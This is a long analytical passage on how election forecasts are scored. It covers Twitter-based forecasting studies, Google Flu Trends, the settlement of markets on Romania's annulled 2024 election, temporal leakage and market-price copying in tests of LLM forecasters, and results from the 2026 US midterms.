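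None of these studies traces planted text into a published election forecast. A fabricated poll should have little effect on forecasts of a national race, because forecasters would also see dozens of real polls and market prices. A local race with one poll and little press coverage looks more like the obscure questions that led chatbots to Pravda sites, and a single fabricated poll could be most of what a forecaster finds about it.

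## What counts as the right answer in election forecasting

Whether a forecast counts as right depends on the standard used to judge it, and that standard can change. Researchers choose which result to score the forecast against, which rival forecast to compare it with and who judges what a tweet means, and many have made these choices after learning the election result. Platforms also change from one study to the next, and in Romania a court cancelled the election.

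### Predictions made after the result

Gayo-Avello began his 2012 list of the field's flaws with "It's not prediction at all!" because he had found only backtests, which test a method on elections whose results are already known. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2012) agreed in *It's tough to make predictions …* that, despite computer scientists' claims, nobody seemed to have tried to predict an election in advance.

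In his longer review, Gayo-Avello counted 16 attempts to match tweets to election results, about half of them successful. Most of these races had only two serious contenders, so a coin toss would have done about as well.

Hindsight can help more when a researcher has more choices to make. These include which dates, keywords and parties to use (such as the Pirate Party in 2009), whether to count tweets or users, and whether to remove retweets. Suppose a method's errors in two-way races follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single version has a 16% chance of landing within 2 points of the result. If a researcher tries ten versions with independent errors, the chance that at least one lands that close is 82%. Versions built from the same tweets make similar errors, so the real chance is lower than 82% but still higher than 16%. A researcher will also look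 for a mistake in the data after an absurd forecast, but will probably stop looking after a good one.

Gayo-Avello's remedy was for anyone with a method to publish a forecast of the next election, since elections take place all the time. Tests of LLM forecasters on past questions need a similar precaution because of temporal leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model.

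Many later researchers still test their methods on elections whose results are already known. *From Digital Data to Electoral Forecasts* (Maruyama and Digiampietri, 2026) reviewed 80 studies from 2020 to 2025, and its criteria allowed methods tested only on past elections. In 21 of the studies, at least part of the evaluation compared the forecast with the result in words or charts, without a numerical score. The review found no evidence that social-media forecasts had become as accurate as polls.

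### Incumbency as the forecast to beat

Mark Huberty, a political scientist at Berkeley, published daily forecasts of the 2012 US House elections before the vote. *Multi-cycle forecasting of Congressional elections with social media* (Huberty, 2013) describes his model. He collected about 260,000 tweets naming candidates in 313 districts in 2010, replaced each candidate's name with a marker for the party, and counted pairs of neighbouring words. He then used machine learning to find which pairs went with Democratic and Republican wins. In 2012 he applied the same model to 1.3 million new tweets from 369 districts, and he released his code.

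A programming error in this test corrupted the last few days of forecasts and made the accuracy seem to collapse, so Huberty later recalculated those forecasts from the raw tweets.

Huberty compared the model with a baseline, a simple rule that any useful forecast should beat. His rule was that the party holding a seat keeps it. Sitting members usually win American elections, so calling half of all races correctly is a poor baseline. The table shows the percentage of seats that the model and the rule each predicted correctly.

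| Election | Party holding the seat | Seats | Huberty's model | "The party keeps the seat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Democrats | 200 | 86 | 69 |
| 2010 | Republicans | 113 | 99 | 98 |
| 2012 | Democrats | 159 | 85 | 90 |
| 2012 | Republicans | 189 | 90 | 91 |

Over all these seats, the model was right about 91% of the time in 2010, compared with about 79% for the rule. In 2012 it was right about 88% of the time, compared with about 91% for the rule. Redrawn boundaries had also created 21 seats with no sitting party, and the model was right in two-thirds of them.

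The model's accuracy in Democratic seats hardly changed, although Huberty describes the result as a collapse. The rule improved because Democrats lost many seats in 2010 and few in 2012. The model had plenty of upsets to detect in 2010, but it predicted too many in 2012, and each false alarm was a seat that the rule got right. A method that beats the baseline in one unusual year may therefore have shown only that the baseline was weak that year.

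The 2010 model had also learned to identify incumbents from tweets. Its most influential word pairs included "congressman" or "representative" next to a candidate's marker. Gayo-Avello had warned against such roundabout methods, calling them a "Rube Goldberg version of the baseline".

Huberty then tested the volume method in a form close to that of DiGrazia and colleagues, whose *More Tweets, More Votes* had linked mentions to votes in House races. On the 2010 results his fitted formula was

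Republican share of the vote = 22.0 + 0.62 × previous Republican share + 5.4 × Republican share of tweets

where the share of tweets runs from 0 to 1. The last term is statistically significant, so the association between mentions and votes is real. It is also small. Raising a candidate's share of tweets from 40% to 60% adds about one point to the predicted vote. The formula accounts for 71% of the variation in results with the tweets and 70% without them. In races decided by 10 points or less, it picked the winner 63% of the time in 2010 and 53% of the time in 2012. A sentiment version did no better against incumbency in 2012.

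The test covers only two elections in one country, but Huberty (2015) later extended the conclusion to Germany and other democracies in the abstract of *Can we vote with our tweet?* He wrote that all known methods based on social media had failed at true forward-looking forecasts, apparently because of the nature of social media and not because of flaws in the algorithms. That explanation is harder to prove than the failure itself, since someone may still develop a better algorithm.

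Choosing a baseline also involves judgment. Farrell pointed out that political scientists had their own forecasting models, which would have been harder to beat than the incumbency baseline. Gayo-Avello's baseline for vote shares, which repeats the previous result, gives no forecast for a new party or an independent candidate.

### Labels and polls treated as truth

Some standards for a right answer are human opinions. To train a sentiment classifier, researchers usually have people label a few thousand tweets as positive, negative or neutral, then score the classifier by how often it matches their labels. But "Another triumph for our brilliant senator" can be praise or mockery, so two careful readers may label it differently. A tweet that attacks a candidate's critics also poses a problem, because its tone is negative but its author supports the candidate.

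Disagreement of this kind distorts the score. Suppose each tweet is really either positive or negative, the labels are right with probability a, the classifier is right with probability c, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then

measured accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − c)

If 85% of the labels are right, a classifier that is right 95% of the time scores only 81.5%. A classifier that copies all the labelers' mistakes, such as taking mockery for praise, could score 100% while being right only 85% of the time, so choosing the higher score would mean choosing the worse classifier. Bot labels have the same weakness because they also rest on human judgment.

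Irony is a problem in practice as well as in theory. Gayo-Avello cites a study of the 2012 Republican primaries in which Mejova and colleagues trained a classifier with methods that were advanced for the time. It performed poorly, and the researchers found a lot of humor and sarcasm, especially in negative tweets. Maruyama and Digiampietri still list irony among the recurring problems in studies up to 2025. They also report that neutral messages made up as much as 70% of the data in some studies. On data that was 70% neutral, a program that labeled every message neutral would be right 70% of the time, but its output would give no information about the candidates.

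Polls serve as the standard when researchers want to score a signal every day and not just on election day. O'Connor and colleagues did this in 2010. The trouble is that polls miss too. If the errors of the signal and the poll are unrelated, then on average

(signal − poll)² = (signal − truth)² + (poll − truth)²

If polls typically miss by 3 points, a signal that matched opinion perfectly would seem to miss by 3 points when scored against them. A signal that has learned from polls shares their errors, so it agrees with them more closely than it should. *A Systematic Review of Predicting Elections Based On Social Media Data* reports low success for counting and sentiment on Twitter and better results for statistical models trained with polls. Such models may well forecast better, but their agreement with the polls isn't evidence of it. Gayo-Avello advised scoring forecasts against the election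 itself.

### Platforms that change between studies

A method can also fail because the platform it measures has changed. The best-measured example is Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, which used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Its developers compared 50 million common searches with past figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and kept the 45 that fitted best. The estimates came out a week or two before the CDC's. Gayo-Avello lists the research behind Google Flu Trends among the studies that made forecasting from online traces look promising.

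Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and Google revised it. In 2014, David Lazer and three colleagues compared its estimates with the CDC's figures in the journal Science. The estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, and in the winter of 2012–13 they were more than double the CDC's figure for flu-related doctor visits.

Lazer and colleagues thought Google's own changes to its search engine were a likely cause, though they could not prove this from outside the company. In 2011 Google began suggesting more related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes could increase flu searches without any increase in flu. A simple baseline that projected the CDC's own figures forward from a few weeks earlier had a mean absolute error of 0.31 percentage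 points, against 0.49 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches did contain useful information, provided that someone kept correcting them against real data. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

People noticed the failure because the CDC published a new figure every week. An election forecaster gets a result every few years and may not notice that a platform has changed until after the vote. In Huberty's data, the number of tweets per district roughly quadrupled in two years, and the issues people tweeted about changed too. He concluded that elections and the population on Twitter were both too unstable for a formula fitted to one election to still work in the next.

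Researchers often cannot repeat an old study, even to check it. Twitter's rules led them to share lists of tweet IDs instead of the tweets, so anyone repeating the work had to download the text again, and tweets that had been deleted or came from suspended accounts were no longer available. Suppose a study counted 1,000 tweets for each of two candidates, and 10% of the first candidate's tweets and 30% of the second's have since disappeared. Someone repeating the study exactly would count 900 and 700 tweets, which would turn a tie into a 56% to 44% lead for the first candidate.

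Maruyama and Digiampietri note that limits on data access since 2023 have made studies even harder to repeat, although Twitter's free interface had supplied only about 1% of tweets. Nearly three-quarters of the studies they reviewed relied on a single kind of data, most often from Twitter.

### Romania's annulled election

Even with fixed methods and a stable platform, a forecaster still has to decide what counts as the result. Some studies in Gayo-Avello's review used the winner, while others used vote shares or the number of seats. His own 2008 forecast was right about who would win the presidency but wrong about who would win Texas. The official result can also change, as it did in Romania in 2024.

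Călin Georgescu, a pro-Russian ultranationalist running as an independent, was almost unknown a few weeks before the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November, according to PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*. Polls had shown him in single digits. He came first with 22.94%, ahead of the liberal Elena Lasconi with 19.17%, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Suspicion soon fell on TikTok, where he had campaigned.

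The official account then changed twice in a week. On 2 December the Constitutional Court validated the first round. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence notes about the campaign. Two days later the court took up the matter again on its own initiative and unanimously annulled the whole election, according to Election Judgments. Officials halted voting abroad and preparations for the second round, due on 8 December.

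The declassified notes described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, payments of $381,000 from one user to people who promoted Georgescu, and attacks on the election's computer systems. The University of Portsmouth's *Why Romania's election was annulled and what happens next* puts the attacks at more than 85,000 and reports that the intelligence service saw signs of a state sponsor. The interior ministry compared the campaign with Russian operations in Ukraine in 2019 and Moldova in 2024.

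This is reasonable evidence that people coordinated accounts and paid for promotion. It is weaker evidence of who organized this, because a resemblance to earlier Russian operations does not identify the organizer. In December the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a rival of Georgescu's, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up promoting him. The notes also do not show how many of his roughly two million votes came from the campaign, since some voters may have found him on TikTok and liked what they heard.

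The court's stated reasons did not depend on proving Russian involvement. *In historic first, an EU country annuls an election* (Kliment, 2024) reported that the judges had cited evidence of a campaign by an outside state. But *Romania* (2024), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, describes grounds in domestic law. Georgescu had used digital tools in ways that broke the election code and violated the candidates' right to equal opportunities, and his campaign's funding was unclear.

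Critics objected to the decision as well as to the evidence. Lasconi, who would have faced Georgescu in the second round, said the state had failed to defend democracy (JURIST, *Romania Constitutional Court annuls presidential elections amid Russian interference claims*, 2024). The US State Department welcomed the annulment. *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), a legal analysis published the next day, called the decision extreme and deeply concerning, partly because the same court had refused to annul the vote four days earlier. Georgescu took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared it inadmissible (JURIST, *ECHR refuses to overrule Romania court annulment of presidential election*, 2025) without settling whether the intelligence was sound.

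In March 2025 the electoral authorities barred Georgescu from the new election. Nicușor Dan beat George Simion in the second round on 18 May. Turnout in the new first round was 53.21%, close to the 52.56% in the annulled one (International IDEA). But the rerun can't show how many votes Georgescu would have won without TikTok, because voters were choosing from a different list of candidates.

A count of TikTok activity in November 2024 might have pointed to Georgescu when the polls did not. Whether that would make it a good forecast depends on which result it is judged against. It would have been closer than the polls to the votes cast on 24 November, but the court later annulled that vote, and the count would not have helped predict the next president.

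### How prediction markets settled

Prediction markets had to pay out according to their written rules. On Polymarket, traders could bet on five named candidates or on "another candidate", which covered Georgescu. Struct's *Will another candidate win the 2024 Romanian presidential election* reproduces the terms, including that the "another candidate" contract would pay Yes if nobody knew the result by 30 April 2025.

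The contract paid Yes, so traders who had backed Georgescu made money although he never became president, and traders who had correctly bet that he wouldn't become president lost theirs. Polycoach's *Will another candidate win the 2024 Romanian Presidential election?* dates the settlement to 8 December 2024, but this is probably just the scheduled end date, because one trader held a position for 172 days. Counted from the opening on 8 November, that runs to 29 April 2025, the day before the deadline.

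Later contracts dealt with the annulment in other ways.

| Question | Rule that mattered | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Will a candidate other than the five named win the 2024 election? (Polymarket) | Yes if there is no known result by 30 April 2025 | Yes |
| Will someone other than Georgescu or Lasconi win the 2024 runoff? (Polymarket) | Yes if there is no runoff | Late trades valued Yes at 99.9 cents |
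| Who will win the next presidential election? (Polymarket) | Would have followed the November 2024 result if Romania had recertified it | Dan |
| Who will win the first round? (Kalshi) | Opened on 13 December 2024, after the annulment | No for each Georgescu outcome listed |

Struct's *Will another individual win the Romanian presidential election* gives the terms of the runoff contract, and Accrue's *Romania Presidential Election Winner* gives those of the third contract. Kalshi's *Who will win the first round of the Romanian election?* (2024) lists the Kalshi outcomes. After the rerun, Polymarket opened a contract on whether the court would annul Dan's victory too, and it drew about $780,000 in trades (Struct's *Will Romania's court annul the presidential election*).

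The wording of a question can reverse a forecaster's score. Suppose someone gave Georgescu a 5% chance in early November 2024. If the question was whether he would lead the first round, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. If the question was whether he would become the next president, it scores 0.0025, close to perfect. The "another candidate" contract resolved Yes because of a deadline clause, so a 5% forecast on it scores 0.90, although the 2024 election had no winner. Anyone who later builds a test from settled markets will find a Yes in the record, which doesn't by itself show that the deadline clause decided the result instead of a vote.

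## How language-model forecasters score, and what the scores measure

Most tests of LLM forecasters use questions that have already settled, like those about Romania, because researchers can score the answers at once, while new questions can take months or years to settle. The risk in these backtests is that the model has access to the outcome or to information that reveals it.

### How the answers leak into a backtest

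Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found examples of most of the ways temporal leakage can happen. Leakage is hard to prevent when the model can search the web, because the dates search engines use to filter results are often wrong. One search for pages from January to September 2024 returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October.

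A second model can filter out pages like that, as in Murphy's system. But the earlier versions of some of those pages would have misled a forecaster, so the remaining evidence may be better than a real forecaster would have had.

Later events also affect the order of search results, and filtering by date does not correct this. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, one of the top results explained how the Electoral College works. That article had little to do with the date until the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Similarly, a search today for Romanian election news from October 2024 might put articles about Călin Georgescu near the top, although few people were writing about him then. A frozen archive like Hindcast's keeps out later edits, and a search that only matches words cannot rank pages by what happened afterwards. But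 Paleka and colleagues warn that a search this simple may find much less.

A model's training data can also contain the answer. Researchers often assume that the data end at the developer's stated cutoff date, but that date is only approximate. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Paleka and colleagues asked this model when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. After they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that this may have been a guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. They consider the model's release date the only safe cutoff to assume.

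A more recent backtest set its cutoff too early for some of the models it tested. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions without search, and classed a question as "post-cutoff" if it settled on or after 30 June 2025. According to the paper's own table, however, the training text of Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran to July 2025, that of Claude Opus 4.6 to August 2025, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 to January 2026. Some of the "post-cutoff" questions therefore settled before these models' training text ended.

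The mistake probably did not matter much. The one Claude model with an earlier cutoff, Opus 4.1, had the best Brier score on these questions, 0.183, against 0.186 to 0.192 for the other three. All four did only slightly better than always forecasting the base rate, which scored about 0.216. Two smaller models from Alibaba matched the base rate or did worse. Li and colleagues also found signs of memory in heavily traded questions, which were relatively easy for the models when they concerned older events and relatively hard when they concerned newer ones.

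The choice of questions can reveal the answers even when the model remembers nothing. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher includes the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can only have settled by 2025 if the answer is no. A model that knows the date of the test can work this out without knowing that she died. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test set had settled early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another were trivial for a similar reason. If a forecaster scores 0.20 on ordinary questions and 0 on the 10% that are trivial, its average improves to 0.18, a gain almost as large as the Claude models' lead over the base rate.

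Questions that researchers write from old news articles have a different weakness, reporting bias. One set included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers with no real ability to forecast answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set correctly.

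Training a model on past questions creates similar problems. A model that learns from one question who won a presidential election can then answer another about who would win the primary of the winner's party. Sorting the training questions by date helps only partly.

Live questions avoid all of these leaks because nobody knows the answer when the model makes its forecast. A model can still copy human forecasts, though, and the questions may differ from the ones that matter to a user.

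### How close the best systems are to skilled people

ForecastBench and Metaculus both run live tests, and by 2026 both had found the best AI systems close to the best human forecasters.

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from public records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent documents, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning.

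The test comparing Cassi's system with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so these systems may be slightly less accurate than the superforecasters, but the data don't rule out a tie. On a preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions alone, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters.

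Thirty-nine superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions once, on 21 July 2024, and AI systems have answered different questions since then. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts the scores for how hard each question was, but it acknowledges that the comparison between humans and AI becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters worked alone and under severe time pressure, although teamwork is known to improve their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. Its complaint about teams is still fair, because several of the best AI systems combine many forecasts, while the humans could not consult each other.

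Metaculus compares people and bots on the same questions at the same time. Ten professional forecasters and the bots answer separately, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines the professionals into one team and ten bots into another. It picks those ten by their results on questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot cannot join the team through luck on the shared questions. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

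score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

A score of 0 means the teams did equally well. If the professionals gave the actual outcome a 50% chance and the bots gave it 41%, the score is about −20. The table shows the averages from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Did the professionals win significantly? |
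|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals have won every round, but their lead in the summer of 2026 was only 0.26 points (p = 0.935). These figures imply a margin of error of roughly 6 points in either direction, so the bots could be somewhat better or somewhat worse than the professionals. The change since mid-2025 is much larger than this margin.

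The average also doesn't show differences between individuals. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding weaker bots to the team made it worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Metaculus reported that in the spring, the bots did better than the professionals on questions that asked for a number (3.47) and worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51), but it considered the samples too small for firm conclusions. It did not give separate results for elections, one of 17 subjects in that tournament.

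Other tournaments have had similar results. De Neufville wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August. A year earlier, he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but readers can check his count on the public leaderboard.

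A bot's rank depends on who else takes part. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots placed 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 cup. It also placed 33rd among the 54 who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

These results supersede older claims that LLMs cannot forecast, but they are only indirect evidence on whether LLMs inherit the biases of online discourse. Forecasting next month's share price or the number of cars Tesla will deliver does not depend on what people post about politics. A model could forecast these very well and still overestimate how favorably voters see a candidate, as the models did with Kamala Harris.

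### How much of the score comes from the market price

For market questions, the ForecastBench prompt includes the market price from the day the organizers compiled the questions, ten days before forecasts are due. The superforecasters also had this price, and one of them explained a forecast by writing that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

Some models did little more than repeat the prices in their prompts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The model gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half its forecasts were within 0.5 points of the price.

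Copying the market works because a forecaster controls only one part of the expected Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance. A copier's forecast has the same error as the market's, which is usually small when many people are trading. A forecaster who works independently and is typically 15 points from the true chance adds 0.0225 to the expected score. A copier who knows nothing about the subject adds only 0.0025 if the market is typically 5 points off, and so will do better.

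Many of these questions are nearly settled, which also helps the copier. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated ForecastBench's market scores from its published data and code, using 423,396 forecasts. Half of the market questions had a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%. The next table shows the main results converted back to Brier scores, after ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment.

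| Forecast | Adjusted Brier score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own runs of models, without the price | 0.235 |
| The same, with the price in the prompt | 0.102 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 0.085 |
| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI's system | 0.055 |

Ordinary models did little better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the price. Adding it to the prompt made their forecasts much more accurate, but they would have scored better still by submitting the price unchanged.

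Dominus then tested each entry against the market. Of 527 entries with at least 50 settled market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. The test was slightly harsh because it used the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer and more accurate than the one in the prompt. Even an entry that copied the price in its prompt would fall behind. But 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than a copy of the older price, so the main finding does not depend on which price is used.

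Two entries did better than the market price: Cassi's system, with a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters, with 0.017. Dominus warns that anyone who runs 527 tests will find some apparent winners by luck. Excluding the entries that were clearly worse than the market leaves 90. If none of those had a real advantage, about 2.5%, or two, would still seem to beat the price, which is the number observed. After a standard correction for running many tests at once, no entry reliably beat the market.

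Dominus nevertheless thinks these two results should be read without the correction, because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters, because the organizers chose them as the standard of comparison in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system in July because it had ranked first on market questions, and Dominus tested it in August on what must be largely the same questions. An entry picked as the best of several hundred will usually look good on the data used to pick it. A fair test would use only questions that settle after July.

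Cassi's result is still hard to explain as simple copying, because a system that copies the market price can at best match it. But a system could beat one market by copying another. Manifold, one of the platforms that supply the questions, uses play money, and a system with web access could look up the same event on an exchange where traders risk real money. Good Judgment complained in *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July results, that nobody had examined whether the leading systems forecast independently or just combine market prices. It also pointed out that some "market questions" concerned matters such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a model can answer largely from climate data.

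*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, approaches the problem in a different way. Comparing a forecaster's Brier score with the market's cannot change a ranking, because when everyone answers the same questions, the market's score is the same number for each of them:

lead over the market = market's average score − forecaster's average score

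The forecaster with the best Brier score therefore always has the biggest lead, even if it reached that score mostly by copying the price. The study instead measures how much adding the model's forecast to the price improves predictions of the outcomes. A copy of the price adds nothing, but a forecast that is less accurate than the price can still help if its errors are different from the price's.

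Over 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, including the models' forecasts raised the probability given to the actual outcome by only about 0.1% of its value, and newer models did no better than older ones. Including the superforecasters' forecasts raised it by about 9%, for example from 60% to almost 66%. The superforecaster figure comes from a single round with 56 market questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The researchers also build forecasting systems themselves.

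Most of the models in that study were ForecastBench's own runs, which did not do extensive research. Systems that outside teams had built to search and use tools seemed to add slightly more, but the researchers call this signal fragile. The study's finding is therefore compatible with Cassi's system having a real advantage. Metaculus's results also suggest that the best systems can forecast without copying the professionals they compete against, whose forecasts are hidden from them, though the bots could still look up prediction markets on the same events.

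If a model mostly follows the market price, its score measures how well traders handled misleading posts, planted stories and unrepresentative samples, and tells us little about how well the model would handle them. This would matter most in a local election with no active market, where the model would have to judge the evidence itself. ForecastBench's figures for models without the price are a better guide to how an ordinary model would do there.

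### Errors from false memories

Some forecasting errors come from a model recalling accurate training text incorrectly, not from who posts online or what they say. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly recalled that Anna Sawai had won an Emmy for best drama actress but misdated the ceremony by a week.

The researchers tested whether faulty memories are associated with faulty forecasts, using Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model about 1,300 Polymarket questions that had settled between 2023 and the start of 2025. An answer scored 0 if the model remembered the wrong outcome, 0.5 if it remembered the right outcome but got supporting facts wrong, and 1 if both were right. They recorded separately when a model said it did not remember. The models then forecast 1,350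 questions that were still open, without search.

For each new question, the researchers found the ten most similar past questions and checked how well the model recalled their outcomes. Forecasts were worst where the model recalled the wrong outcomes. Replacing one partly correct memory with a wrong one was associated with an increase of about 0.02 in squared forecast error, a measure similar to the Brier score. Replacing it with no memory was associated with an increase of only about 0.007. Fully correct memories gave no significant advantage over partly correct ones. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrelated past questions instead.

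A model that cannot recall a past election can default to a cautious forecast, but one that wrongly recalls an incumbent losing may treat the defeat as evidence about the next race. That would explain the difference, but the study does not establish that false memories cause bad forecasts. Both the false memories and the bad forecasts could come from a third factor, such as thin coverage of a subject in the training text, as Bhaskara and colleagues acknowledge.

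Their measure of error is also weak because the open questions had no outcomes yet, so the researchers scored the models by how far their forecasts were from the market price. This penalizes a model for disagreeing with the market even when the model is right, and gives a perfect score to one that copies the price. The study is still a useful warning that a forecaster can fail on clean data. Elections were among the subjects the models remembered best, so false memories may do less harm there than elsewhere. Searching should also help if a model uses it to check the results of past elections.

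### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and the poll-based models and the markets had favored them in both. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) compared the final forecasts. Morris runs FiftyPlusOne, a polling website with its own election model, so he was evaluating his own forecast as well as his competitors'.

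| Forecaster | Chance of a Democratic House (%) | Brier score | Chance of a Democratic Senate (%) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne (poll-based model) | 98 | 0.0003 | 79 | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin (poll-based model) | 96 | 0.0016 | 82 | 0.032 |
| Polymarket | 94.5 | 0.003 | 76 | 0.056 |
| Kalshi | 94 | 0.004 | 75.5 | 0.060 |

These scores are weak evidence of skill, because each depends on one event. The more confident a forecaster was in the Democrats, the better it scored, and someone who declared a Democratic victory certain in both chambers would have scored a perfect 0. Paleka and colleagues warn about this problem in tests of LLMs. Many questions about the politics of 2025 depended on who won the presidency in 2024, so a forecaster who assumed one candidate was certain to win had an even chance of an excellent score on all of them. A cautious forecaster would score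 better on average but would seldom rank first.

Morris also reports that his model beat Kalshi's forecast for control of each chamber on all 95 days from 1 August to the election. All 95 days were scored against the same result, so they are not 95 separate tests. The comparison shows that his model was consistently more optimistic about the Democrats than traders were.

Individual races give more evidence, although they tend to swing together. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports a *New York Times* finding that, for most of the campaign, prediction markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and similar data. Markets did better near the end, when the polls had become stale. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, accepts that markets were ahead in individual races in the last days, but emphasizes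 that his model was ahead for most of the cycle. McClure (2026), in *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions*, found that Polymarket scored better than Silver Bulletin's model in the House races, but cautions that one election does not show that it is the better forecaster in general.

Superforecasters did slightly better than Polymarket on 16 Senate races, with an average Brier score of 0.086 against 0.101 on the day before the vote, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). These scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where counting had not finished. If the Republican won there, they would be 0.108 and 0.130.

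Almost all of the gap comes from four states. In Iowa, superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. In Ohio the figures were 85% and 74%, in Michigan 84% and 75%, and in South Carolina 30% and 26%. All four Democrats won. The superforecasters may have judged each race better, or they may have had a single correct hunch that the country was moving towards the Democrats. We can't tell which from sixteen races held on the same day.

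In past elections, markets have been most useful when polls were scarce. Rossbach (2026), in *When Do Prediction Markets Improve Election Forecasts?*, averaged a model based on polls and other political data with market prices for Senate and governors' races in 2022 and 2024. Ninety days before the vote, this lowered the model's Brier score by 28% in both years. At thirty days, the gain was 5% in 2022 and 14% in 2024. The day before the election, averaging made the forecast worse in 2022 and hardly changed it in 2024. The early gain was larger in close races and in races with few polls.

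Rossbach's result does not directly contradict the 2026 result, in which markets improved relative to models as the vote approached, because a price can improve a model's forecast when the two are combined even if the price is less accurate on its own. Rossbach's result suggests that an LLM forecaster benefits most from following the price early in a campaign and in thinly polled races.

No one appears to have published scored probabilities from LLM forecasters for individual 2026 races. Verasight scored its simulated Senate voters on the size of the lead, not on each candidate's chance of winning. The Metaculus tournaments include election questions, but a handful each season would be too few to compare LLMs with poll-based models.

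In an informal test by Wheeler, who writes a partisan newsletter, six of ten chatbots changed their Senate prediction when he withheld the polls. He asked each chatbot for one answer and no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or compare the predictions with the markets.
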